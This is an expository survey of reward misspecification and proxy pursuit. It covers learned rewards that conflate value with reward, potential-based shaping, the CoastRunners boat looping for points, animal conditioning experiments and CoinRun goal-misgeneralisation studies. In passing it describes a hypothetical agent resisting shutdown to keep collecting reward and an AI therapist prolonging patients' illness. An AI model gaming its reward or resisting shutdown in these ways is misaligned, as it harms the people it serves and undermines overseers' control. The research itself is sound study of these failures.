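In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues used a learned reward to train an agent to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key that completes the level. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can do it only once, but it can return to the top of the ladder repeatedly. The agent stayed on the ladder. Marklund and colleagues point to a video of the run in which the learned reward is high when the agent moves up the ladder. This fits their explanation that a step towards the goal was rewarded as if it were the goal, although a video of one agent can't rule out other faults in the learned reward. In a second game, *Private Eye*, the agent kept moving left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it jumped and missed, so the learned reward may have been rewarding near misses, which Marklund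 and colleagues treat as a separate fault.

In one hypothetical case, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion such as handwashing, at first for a minute and later for longer. If the reward model rewards each short abstention, curing a patient reduces the therapist's future reward, because cured patients leave. The therapist gets the most reward by prompting one-minute abstentions indefinitely.

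In the other case, Marklund and colleagues describe how an agent could come to resist shutdown. Suppose people want the agent to shut down, and they reward it for steps towards shutting down as well as for shutting down itself. The agent can then get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. This differs from the familiar worry that an agent will resist being switched off because it needs to keep running to achieve its other goals.

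### How a reward model learns value from people's choices

Designers who can't write down a reward often learn one from people's choices. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and a program fits a reward that accounts for many such choices. The standard method assumes that people judge each clip by the total reward within it. Marklund and Van Roy argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) that people also consider what will probably happen after the clip ends. A chess player would usually prefer a clip that ends with the capture of the opponent's queen, because the capture makes a win more likely, even though winning is the player's only goal.

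For a clip that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the two scores are:

| | Score of the clip |
|---|---|
| How the person chooses | $r(s_0) + \dots + r(s_{T-1}) + V_*(s_T)$ |
| What the program fits | $\hat r(s_0) + \dots + \hat r(s_{T-1}) + \hat r(s_T)$ |

In both models, the probability of choosing the first clip is $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the first clip's score minus the second's. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

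Suppose both clips start in the same state and last one step, with one ending in state $a$ and the other in state $b$. The starting state contributes the same reward to both, so it cancels out. The person chooses the first clip with probability $\sigma(V_*(a) - V_*(b))$, and the fitted model predicts $\sigma(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b))$. With unlimited data, the best fit makes these probabilities equal, so

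$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(b) = V_*(a) - V_*(b)$$

If a chain of comparisons links every state to every other, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. This is complete conflation, with $\beta = 1$, and Marklund and colleagues prove it as their second theorem.

In the three-state example, suppose a person compares staying in the intermediate state with moving on to the goal. The goal's value is higher by 1.19, so the person prefers moving on 77% of the time. The learned reward reproduces this preference, with 19.8 for the goal and 18.6 for the intermediate state. But the person compared single moves, while an agent that maximises the learned reward adds up rewards over an unlimited run. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state, where it collects 18.6 at every step, because the full cycle yields only 38.4 every 102 steps.

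Marklund and colleagues prove that this failure occurs for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, provided that

$$M > \frac{1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the right-hand side is 1.01. The goal is worth pursuing only if $M$ exceeds 1, so the failure occurs in almost every case where it is. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too, but their theorem covers only one-step comparisons.

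A possible remedy is to fit the reward and the value as two separate functions. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the fitted reward then ranks long-run outcomes as the person would, under two assumptions. The person's preferences over unlimited futures must follow some reward function, and their preferences between clips must match their preferences between the futures they imagine following each clip. The result holds even if the person's expectations are wrong. In one example, a robot is looking for treasure on a grid, and the person favours moving left because they mistakenly believe that a robot leaving the left edge will reappear on the right, near the treasure. Fitting the two functions separately puts this mistake in the value function and leaves the reward function correct. In practice the separation may be imperfect, and in an environment like the three-state example even slight conflation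 can cause the failure.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewarding intermediate steps can make a task easier to learn. Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that a reward that exactly matches the task, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, can be hard to learn from, so experts often use trial and error to find a replacement that gives rewards more frequently. This practice is called *reward shaping*.

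Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses a bicycle to show how shaping can go wrong. The bicycle moves along a row of positions and earns 100 for reaching the goal, while each move that doesn't reach it carries a penalty of 1. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain 1 from each round trip without ever reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm met this problem in 1998 with a more complicated simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

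The solution is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this in general. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds the following bonus to each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential in the bicycle example rises by 3 with each position forward and there is no discounting, a move forward still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4. Going back and forth therefore loses 2 in total, just as it did without the bonus.

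The method works because the bonuses cancel along any path. Each state's potential enters the total once as the agent arrives and leaves it again as the agent departs. With a discount below 1 and bounded potentials, only the first term survives:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total bonus depends on where the agent starts, not on what it does. Every policy's return from a given state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of bonus may make a worse policy optimal.

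The value function is a particularly good potential. In the three-state example, using it as a potential gives the agent a bonus of 18.6 for entering the intermediate state, a bonus of 1.2 for going on to the goal, and a penalty of 19.8 for returning to the common state. Staying in the intermediate state earns no bonus. Rewarding the agent with these values for being in a state ruins its behaviour, but using them to reward changes of state is harmless.

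For this reason, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, take a milder view of rewards learned from people. They assume that people judge clips by how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones. A reward fitted to such choices approximates the *advantage* of each action, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for the others. Using the exact advantage function as a reward preserves the best policies. Shaping the true reward with the value function as the potential gives the same reward. In the three-state example, this reward would be −1.19 for every step the agent waits in the intermediate state.

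The two groups' assumptions about people are closer than their conclusions suggest. If two clips start in the same state and chance plays no part, people who judge them by anticipated reward will make the same choices as people who judge them by the quality of the decisions. The difference is that Marklund and colleagues fit a score for each state, which the agent can collect by waiting there, while Knox and colleagues fit a score for each action, so waiting can score badly even in a valuable state.

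Fitted advantages contain errors, however, and Knox and colleagues found that these errors matter when the agent can move in a loop. If the scores around some loop add up to more than zero, the agent does best by repeating it forever, and if every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent will end the task even when it should continue. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, they compared agents that maximised the total of the learned scores with agents that chose the highest-scoring action at each step. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better. Mistaking advantage for reward was therefore usually harmless in these worlds, but it sometimes introduced an arbitrary bias towards ending the task or continuing it.

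Knox and colleagues also note that developers of chat models such as ChatGPT treated each reply as a complete task during this kind of training, so the agent has no reason to give a worse reply now to collect more reward in later turns. Training for total reward over a whole conversation would remove this protection.

Potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy faster. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, adding the bonus produces the same updates as starting the agent's value estimates at the potentials. The bonus therefore acts as a first guess about value, which further learning can correct. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the benefit depends on the agent's initial estimates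 and the task's own rewards. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that can change the best policy. Their success shows that such bonuses need not cause harm, especially when designers can watch the robot and adjust the reward.

### The boat race

The best-known case of an agent collecting such rewards in a loop comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that most people would take to be about finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

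The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after it knocked them over. It drove in a large circle, timing each lap to hit the targets as they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

The agent was good at earning the reward it was given, so this is reward misspecification, not goal misgeneralisation. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. A potential that increased with distance along the course would have rewarded the boat for moving forward and penalised it for turning back, so a full circle would have given no net reward. The case doesn't exactly fit Marklund and colleagues' formula, because the score didn't combine the points for targets with a reward for finishing. But the trouble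 has the same cause as in their example, because the agent could collect points for a step towards the finish any number of times without finishing.

OpenAI suggested that learning from human demonstrations, or a very small amount of human feedback, might have prevented the circling. Feedback can remove a fault that people can see. But the agent stuck on the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* had a learned reward, and if conflation explains why it got stuck, that reward had the same weakness.

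### When maximising a proxy does no harm

Marklund and colleagues proved their theorems about misalignment only for the three-state example and leave a general version to future work. They also expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. The example shows that slight conflation *can* be disastrous, but not how often. Even within the example, an agent trained at $\beta = 0.05$ behaves perfectly although the reward it maximises is faulty.

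In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to examine what separates harmful proxies from harmless ones. In this model, resources are limited, and the proxy counts only some of the several features of the world that matter. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on those features could have raised the proxy instead.

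Suppose that happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ matter equally, neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so maximising the proxy is better than doing nothing, but still far from the best. In another of Neth's examples, the best state has as little as possible of the feature that the proxy leaves out, and maximising the proxy loses no value.

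Neth proposes two conditions for harm. Under *Minimal Balance*, every best state keeps at least one of the omitted features above its minimum, so maximising the proxy can't reach a best state. The stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and that reducing it to the minimum would make the world worse than it is now, whatever else improved. Maximising the proxy then eventually does more harm than leaving things alone. Neth's results don't describe how quickly these outcomes occur.

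A conflated reward still counts the goal, unlike a proxy that simply omits something. In both cases, the harm depends on what the agent has to give up to get more of the proxy. In the three-state example, the scarce resource is time, and each step the agent waits in the intermediate state delays its next visit to the goal.

A stricter standard for a safe proxy is that no change of policy should raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. A pair of rewards that meets this standard is called *unhackable*. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* shows that when agents can choose their actions at random with any probabilities, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. If the agent is restricted to a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist.

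The three-state example at $\beta = 0.05$ fails this stricter standard, even though the policy that maximises the proxy also maximises the true reward. An agent that never leaves the common state earns 0 on both rewards. Suppose training changes it so that it completes the cycle but waits an extra 100 steps in the intermediate state each time. Its proxy average rises to 0.09, while its true average falls to −0.40. Training until the proxy reached its maximum would eliminate the waiting, but stopping at this point would leave the agent with a lower true reward than when it started.

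## Experiments with animals and people

Unlike the agents discussed so far, animals don't follow learning rules that people wrote, so psychologists have to infer from an animal's behaviour whether a signal has gained value. They usually separate the signal from the reward and measure what the animal will still do for the signal.

### Signals and tokens that animals work for

Sutton and Barto describe an experiment from Ivan Pavlov's laboratory in which a dog first learned that the sound of a metronome meant food. An assistant then repeatedly showed the dog a black square just before the metronome sounded, without giving it food. After ten of these trials, the dog salivated when it saw the square. The square had gained value from the metronome, which psychologists call *second-order conditioning*.

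The effect is hard to produce because the metronome is losing its own value at the same time. Experimenters also have to rule out the possibility that a dog might salivate at anything new because it expects meals in the laboratory. For comparison, they can give other animals the same two signals at unrelated times.

A stricter test is whether an animal will learn a new action just to produce the signal. If it does, the signal is a *conditioned reinforcer*. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (*A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, 2011) taught rats that when a lever appeared, food was coming. They then gave the rats two holes to poke with their noses. Poking one hole made the lever appear briefly, poking the other did nothing, and neither produced food. The rats poked the first hole more than the second, and more than control rats that had seen the lever and received food at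 unrelated times, so they weren't just poking to make something move.

Animals will also work for tokens. In the tasks in *Inhibitory Control, Shifting, and Working Memory Updating Domains form Cognitive Phenotypes*, non-human primates earn green circles on a touchscreen for correct choices. The circles fill a bar at the top of the screen, and the animal gets water when the bar is full. But a thirsty animal that cares only about water should collect these tokens too, so such tasks don't show that animals value tokens in their own right.

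### Animals that wouldn't let go of their tokens

Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for exhibits and advertisements, found that handling a token sometimes kept an animal from getting its food. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a raccoon that had to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box to get food. It easily learned to pick up a single coin, but once the box was introduced, it had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds. With two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together. The rubbing got worse over time, even though it brought no food.

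Pigs trained to carry wooden coins to a "piggy bank" for food worked quickly at first. Over weeks or months, they began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along the ground with their snouts and tossing them in the air. Making the pigs hungrier didn't help. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't earn enough food in a day.

The Brelands blamed instinct, since the raccoon handled the coins as raccoons handle crayfish, and the pigs rooted as pigs do when they look for food. They called the pattern *instinctive drift*, meaning that learned behaviour drifts towards the animal's natural ways of getting food. One of their chicken exhibits supports this view. The chickens had to peck plastic capsules off a slide, but at least 20% began dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor. They almost never did this during early training,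 when the capsules lay still, but started when the capsules rolled towards them.

Instinct explains what the animals did with the objects, but it explains less well why they did it with these objects. The coins and capsules had regularly come just before food, so the animals could have learned to value them and then handled them instinctively. In another exhibit, chickens pulled a loop to swing a toy bat and got food if the ball reached the back fence. When the Brelands removed the cage that kept the chickens off the field, they chased the ball everywhere, although they had never been able to touch it before. The Brelands didn't train comparison animals that handled the same objects without getting food, so their cases can't separate the two explanations.

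### Pigeons that peck away their food

Experiments with pigeons separate the signal from the reward more cleanly. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes the original procedure, in which Brown and Jenkins lit a small disc on the wall, called a key, shortly before delivering grain. The pigeons didn't have to do anything to get the grain, but 68 of 70 pecked the key within 160 trials. Pigeons in control groups, for which the light didn't come before food, did not reliably peck.

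In 1969, Williams and Williams added a rule that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain, a procedure now called *omission training*. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that most of the pigeons kept pecking, though less than before, and only one collected more than 90% of the available food.

The consequences of pecking still affected the birds' behavior. In a further experiment, Williams and Williams lit a second key alongside the first, and pecks at the second key had no effect. The pigeons moved most of their pecks to that key. When the experimenters swapped the two keys' roles, the birds soon switched. Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, compared a red key, at which pecks cancelled the food, with a white key, at which they made no difference.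 They concluded that pigeons are sensitive to the omission rule even though it doesn't stop them pecking.

The pecking might seem to show a value that resists correction, but the light's value may be roughly accurate. Whenever a pigeon holds back, food follows the light and the light regains value. Suppose that a meal counts as 1 and that the pigeon pecks on a fraction $p$ of trials. Food then follows the light on the remaining trials, so a rule like Rescorla and Wagner's brings the light's value to about

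$$V = 1 - p$$

If the pigeon pecks more often the more it values the light, for example with $p = V$, both settle at one half. Missed meals lower the value when it is above one half, and the meals the pigeon gets raise it when it is below. The pigeon therefore goes on losing half its food indefinitely. By contrast, the value of a key fades once its door is gone, because ignoring the key doesn't restore the door's reward. The pigeon's mistake is to let the light's value control whether it pecks, even though pecking never produces food.

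Other researchers have found much less pecking. In one experiment, seven of 12 pigeons never began to peck under the omission rule. Four of the five that did were then tested with a light that a peck couldn't turn off immediately, and three of those four stopped pecking. This suggests another explanation, which is that turning off the light reinforced the pecking. On trials without a peck, the light went off just as the food arrived, so its going off could have become a conditioned reinforcer.

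Sanabria and colleagues, in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006), estimated that pecking under the omission rule eventually falls close to the level expected without any training. Their light stayed on for a fixed time whatever the pigeon did, so their result fits the same explanation. Lesaint and colleagues suggest instead that pigeons differ, and that the two research groups happened to have different kinds of birds. Either way, the persistent pecking is less universal than the 1969 results suggested.

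Lesaint and colleagues mention two related findings. Hershberger found that chicks failed to learn to run away from visible food when running away was the only way to get it. Guitart-Masip and colleagues found that many people have trouble learning to get a reward by withholding an action.

### Less food, but better signals

Pigeons can also give up food when they choose between options. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* describes the standard task, in which a hungry animal chooses between two options and then waits ten seconds.

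| | Signal shown during the wait | Chance of food after the signal | Chance of food overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative option | Good signal on 20% of trials, bad signal on 80% | 100% after the good signal, 0% after the bad one | 20% |
| Uninformative option | Either of two other signals | 50% after both | 50% |

The signals come after the choice, so the animal can't use them to get more food. An animal that always chooses the informative option gets 60% less food than it could have. Even so, eight pigeons chose that option 97% of the time after 12 training sessions, and they still preferred it after the experimenters swapped the sides of the two options. But when the experimenters made food follow each of the informative option's two colours 20% of the time, the pigeons' choice of that option fell to 12%. The birds could therefore tell which option gave more food. They had preferred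 the worse one because food followed its two colours at different rates.

The learning rules used for artificial agents don't explain this result. If food is worth 1 and the wait is the same for both options, a temporal-difference learner gives the good signal a value of 1 and the bad signal a value of 0. It then values the informative option at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 and the other at 0.5, so it would learn to choose the latter. To prefer the informative option, an animal has to give the good signal more influence than its frequency justifies.

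Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*. At first, their informative option gave a signal that guaranteed food half the time and a blackout, which meant no food, the other half. The alternative always gave a signal that meant a 50% chance of food, so both options yielded the same amount of food on average. The pigeons strongly preferred the informative option. They still preferred it when the researchers reduced the frequency of the good signal to 25% and then to 12.5%, where it yielded only a quarter as much food as the alternative. The birds seem to have compared how good the signals were and largely ignored how often they appeared.

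A rival explanation is that animals find it rewarding to reduce uncertainty. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* argues for this based on how much food animals give up for signals they can't use. Pigeons and starlings choose the informative option even when it gives 80% less food, and rats will give up at least 20%.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit that explanation. A signal that settles a 50% chance removes one bit of uncertainty, while one that settles a 20% chance removes only about 0.72 bits on average, so information should be less attractive in the second case. But pigeons in an earlier experiment chose a 50% option with informative signals over a 75% option without them only 69% of the time, a much weaker preference than the 97% found with 20% against 50%. These results come from separate experiments, so the comparison isn't decisive. A better test would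 use a signal that appears only when no food is coming. Animals should still choose to see it if they value information itself, but not if they value signals of food.

### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

Animals trained on the same signal don't all value it to the same degree. In experiments with rats, a lever appears for eight seconds and then food drops into a nearby tray, whatever the rat does. Some rats, called *sign-trackers*, approach the lever and handle it. Others, called *goal-trackers*, go straight to the tray and wait.

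Flagel and colleagues studied two lines of rats bred for 20 generations according to how actively they explored new places. One line consistently produced sign-trackers and the other goal-trackers. Both learned their responses at the same rate, so the lever predicted food equally well for both. However, when the rats could poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear, the lever was a stronger reinforcer for the sign-trackers. A signal can therefore predict reward well without being equally attractive to every learner.

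The researchers used this difference to study *dopamine*, a chemical messenger in the brain. At first, a burst of dopamine follows an unexpected reward. As the animal learns, the burst often moves to the signal that predicts the reward. The temporal-difference error moves in the same way, and many researchers think dopamine carries this error and helps the animal learn what to expect. Others think dopamine gives these signals *incentive salience*, which makes the animal want them.

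Recordings from five rats in each line showed that the dopamine burst shifted from the food to the lever in sign-trackers, but not in goal-trackers. Flagel and colleagues then gave other rats a drug that blocks dopamine before each of seven training sessions. The drug suppressed approaches to both the lever and the food tray. In an eighth session without the drug, the rats from the sign-tracking line still didn't approach the lever, so they hadn't learned to. The rats from the goal-tracking line went to the tray about as much as rats that had never had the drug, so they had learned normally but had been unable to show it.

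Flagel and colleagues concluded that learning to sign-track needs dopamine and learning to goal-track doesn't. Later research supports the first claim more firmly than the second. The review *Beyond dopamine* reports that several laboratories using different methods have linked dopamine to sign-tracking. But *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2019) found that blocking dopamine can also impair learning to go to the tray. Roughley and Killcross trained rats with either a lever or a clicking sound. A rat can't easily approach a sound, so the rats that heard clicks went to the tray.

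After the drug stopped, the drugged rats at first lagged behind the others in visiting the tray during the clicks, then caught up. Roughley and Killcross saw this only after subtracting the visits rats made when there were no clicks, which the drugged rats had been making at a different rate. Without the subtraction, the drugged rats seemed to respond normally, as in the earlier experiment. The corrected result doesn't directly contradict that experiment, because more than 95% of rats of this kind sign-track when trained with a lever. Their visits to the tray may have depended on the same learning process as sign-tracking. A drug that blocked only the D2 family of dopamine receptors impaired sign-tracking but not goal-tracking, so the two responses differ chemically.

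### Value attached to parts of a scene

Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, built a model that explains how both kinds of rat could learn from the same experience. It combines two learning systems. One is model-based and plans the quickest route to the food, which is to wait at the tray. The other is model-free, and it attaches a value to each object instead of to the whole situation. When an action focuses on an object $f$, such as the lever, the second system updates that object's value:

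$$V(f) \leftarrow V(f) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{f'} V(f') - V(f)\,\big]$$

This is the temporal-difference rule with objects in place of states. The maximum is the value of the best object present in the next situation.

The lever appears only when food is on its way, so its value stays high. The tray remains in place during the roughly 90 seconds between trials, and a rat that checks it then finds it empty. In the model, these empty visits lower the tray's value, so the second system favours the lever even though the food arrives in the tray.

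To choose an action $a$ in a state $s$, the model adds the two systems' scores:

$$\text{score}(a) = (1-\omega)\, A(s,a) + \omega\, V(f_a)$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is the planning system's evaluation of the action, $f_a$ is the object the action focuses on, and $\omega$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The model produces sign-trackers when $\omega$ is high and goal-trackers when it is low. It also reproduces the dopamine results, because the drug disrupts learning in the second system but not in the planning system.

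The explanation depends on the second system attaching value to separate objects. When Lesaint and colleagues replaced that system with an ordinary learner that values whole states, both systems learned to favour the tray, and no weighting of the two produced sign-trackers.

The model predicts that rats will sign-track less if trials are closer together, because the empty tray then has less time to lose value. *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval* (Lee, Gentry and colleagues, 2018) tested this and found that longer gaps between trials increased both sign-tracking and dopamine release. This result is better evidence for the model than its fit to results that were already known.

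Lesaint and colleagues also applied the model to omission training, assuming that the value of the light doesn't add to the value of holding back. With a weight of 0.9, the simulated pigeons kept pecking and lost almost half of their 50 meals per session. With a weight of 0.2, they soon stopped, like the birds in the 2006 study. The researchers chose these settings by hand to match the two sets of results, so the simulation shows only that differences between birds could explain the disagreement.

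### Actions that outlast their purpose

In 1981, Adams and Dickinson used outcome devaluation to test whether rats pressed a lever to get the food it produced. They trained the rats to press for one kind of food while a second kind arrived for free. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two foods. Rats that had learned to avoid the food they had worked for pressed less than rats that had learned to avoid the free food. Both groups had been ill, so the difference showed that the rats were pressing for a particular food.

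Psychologists commonly hold that long training turns such actions into habits, which no longer depend on the value of the result. In *Stimulus control of habits*, for example, some rats received lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and others received harmless salt water. The rats given lithium chloride came to eat significantly fewer food pellets, but their lever pressing was insensitive to the food's loss of value.

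Longer training doesn't always make rats less sensitive to a drop in the value of their food. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained three groups of rats for two, eight or 16 days and then let them eat their fill of the food before the test. Only the rats trained for eight days pressed less. The insensitivity after 16 days could be a habit, but practice can't explain it after two days, so a rat that keeps pressing after its food loses value hasn't necessarily been overtrained.

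The effect of long training has been hard to find in people. One early experiment reported that extensive training made people less sensitive to devaluation, but several attempts to repeat it failed. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reported that longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation, in an experiment that used a game on people's phones instead of a laboratory task. But the people who engaged most with the game were more likely to stay sensitive, even though they got more practice and more rewards.

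Some apparent habits may come from faulty tests. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the experimenter doesn't reduce the reward's value enough, an action aimed at the reward can look like a habit, because the person keeps acting to get a reward that is still worth having. Another test changes the rule so that responding prevents the reward, much as in omission training. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that this test didn't reveal an effect of long training either.

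A similar question about sign-tracking is whether the rat approaches the lever because it expects food it wants. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that making the food worthless reduced goal-tracking but not sign-tracking. That would be good evidence that the lever's attraction no longer depends on the food's current value. However, *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that other researchers have since disputed the finding.

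### Treating a measure as the aim

People can also come to treat a measure as the thing it measures, which accounting researchers call *surrogation*. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers may track satisfaction with a survey score, and its managers may then make decisions as if the score were the goal. In experiments reported by Choi, Hecht and Tayler in 2012, managers paid based on a single measure of the company's strategy were more likely to treat that measure as the strategy than managers paid based on several measures.

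A manager who chases a score for a bonus may know that the score isn't the aim. To separate surrogation (treating a measure as if it were the aim) from self-interest, researchers have to study decisions in which the score no longer affects the manager's pay. The manager still differs from a pigeon pecking a lit key, because someone has told the manager what the measure stands for. The manager's error could therefore come from how people think about abstract aims, rather than from value passing from a reward to a signal.

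### From animals to artificial agents

Conditioned reinforcement is the finding that applies best to artificial agents. Animals will learn new actions to produce a signal that has come before food. An agent trained with temporal-difference errors will likewise learn actions that produce a signal that has come before reward, because the signal raises the agent's prediction of future reward, and this creates a positive error that reinforces the preceding action. The experiments also show that a signal can predict reward without being attractive, so a system that has learned what a proxy predicts won't necessarily pursue it.

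It is less safe to generalise from the cases in which animals lose food. A temporal-difference agent that learns a separate value for each action would learn that pecking the key yields a reward of 0 and holding back yields a reward of 1, so it would stop pecking. It would also choose the option that gives food 50% of the time. To behave like the pigeons, it would need an additional mechanism, such as a tendency to approach any object that has value. Evolution may have given animals this tendency because food is usually close to the things that signal it. Experiments on artificial agents are needed to find out whether training gives them anything similar.

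The findings about habits don't apply directly to artificial agents either. A model-free agent will fail a devaluation test however briefly it has trained, so its failure isn't evidence about the effects of practice. The dopamine experiments apply even less directly, because they show which parts of a rat's brain support a behaviour.

Some of these questions are also easier to answer with artificial agents, because researchers can train many copies of an agent from the same starting point, change a single reward or signal, and know exactly what each copy has experienced. The Brelands couldn't compare their raccoon with an identical one that had handled coins without being fed, or remove the instincts it was born with.

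## Experiments that separate the proxy from the reward in games and mazes

Researchers can train an artificial agent in a game where a proxy and the reward always appear together, then test it after changing the game so that they no longer do. The Brelands couldn't run this test on their raccoon. In most of these experiments the agent doesn't learn during the test, so its behaviour reflects only what it learned before the change.

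The agent also has to keep its skill. Shah and colleagues count a case only if the agent behaves badly in the new situation, visibly keeps the abilities it had in training, and gets a nearly perfect score on some other nontrivial task. Training has to be varied enough to produce general skills, since agents that see too few levels tend to memorise a sequence of moves. Langosco and colleagues used Procgen, a set of simple video games with automatically generated levels, and trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with only the screen's pixels as input.

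The founding experiments date from 2021 and 2022. Before then, the failure was mostly a theoretical concern, although Matthew Barnett had suggested the game of keys and chests in 2019 and Evan Hubinger had suggested the maze with cheese in 2020. Langosco and colleagues released the first version of their paper in May 2021. The next month, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, by jbkjr (Jack Koch's username) and Langosco (2021), described four demonstrations from the project. The networks were small. Brown and Young have since compared agents from more than 100 training procedures.

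### Running past the coin

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level full of enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

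An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their trained agent missed the coin less often than that, so the coin had some influence on its behavior. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so the coin had hardly any influence on its behavior.

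Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. With 100,000 levels, that meant 2,000 in which running to the end was the wrong thing to do. Adam Shimi, commenting on the 2021 post, read the results as a cut to about a third, and noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as random coins became more common. Raising the share of random coins reduced the failure further. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere.

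jbkjr and Langosco also tested a CoinRun agent that Jacob Hilton and other researchers had trained and published earlier. It ignored the coin in the same way. Hilton pointed out that this agent had learned on an older version of the game that looked slightly different, so the test was less familiar to it than jbkjr and Langosco had realised. Hilton still had no doubt that the agent's aim was better described as the end of the level than as the coin.

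### Different lessons in one network

The actor and critic of the agent that ran through the permeable end wall had learned different proxies. The critic gave the highest value to the states just before the wall, but the actor moved through it. Both use the same image-processing layers, so the difference isn't simply that one of them couldn't detect the wall or the coin.

The critic can also mislead researchers about what an agent has learned. The critic of Hilton's published agent seemed to respond positively to the coin in ordinary levels, but that response generally disappeared when jbkjr and Langosco moved the coin. Langosco and colleagues also measured how much each part of the image affected the critic's estimate in their own agent. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, although they could not rule out some influence from the coin.

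After training, the agent chooses its actions without using the critic. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, but it never did.

### Whether running right is a goal

The coin agent may just have a reflex. jbkjr and Langosco themselves suggest that it learned to run right because this is a simple pattern. If so, saying that the agent "wants to reach the end of the level" adds nothing to saying that it keeps moving right. Its behavior at the permeable wall supports this explanation, since it didn't stop at the place it was supposedly trying to reach.

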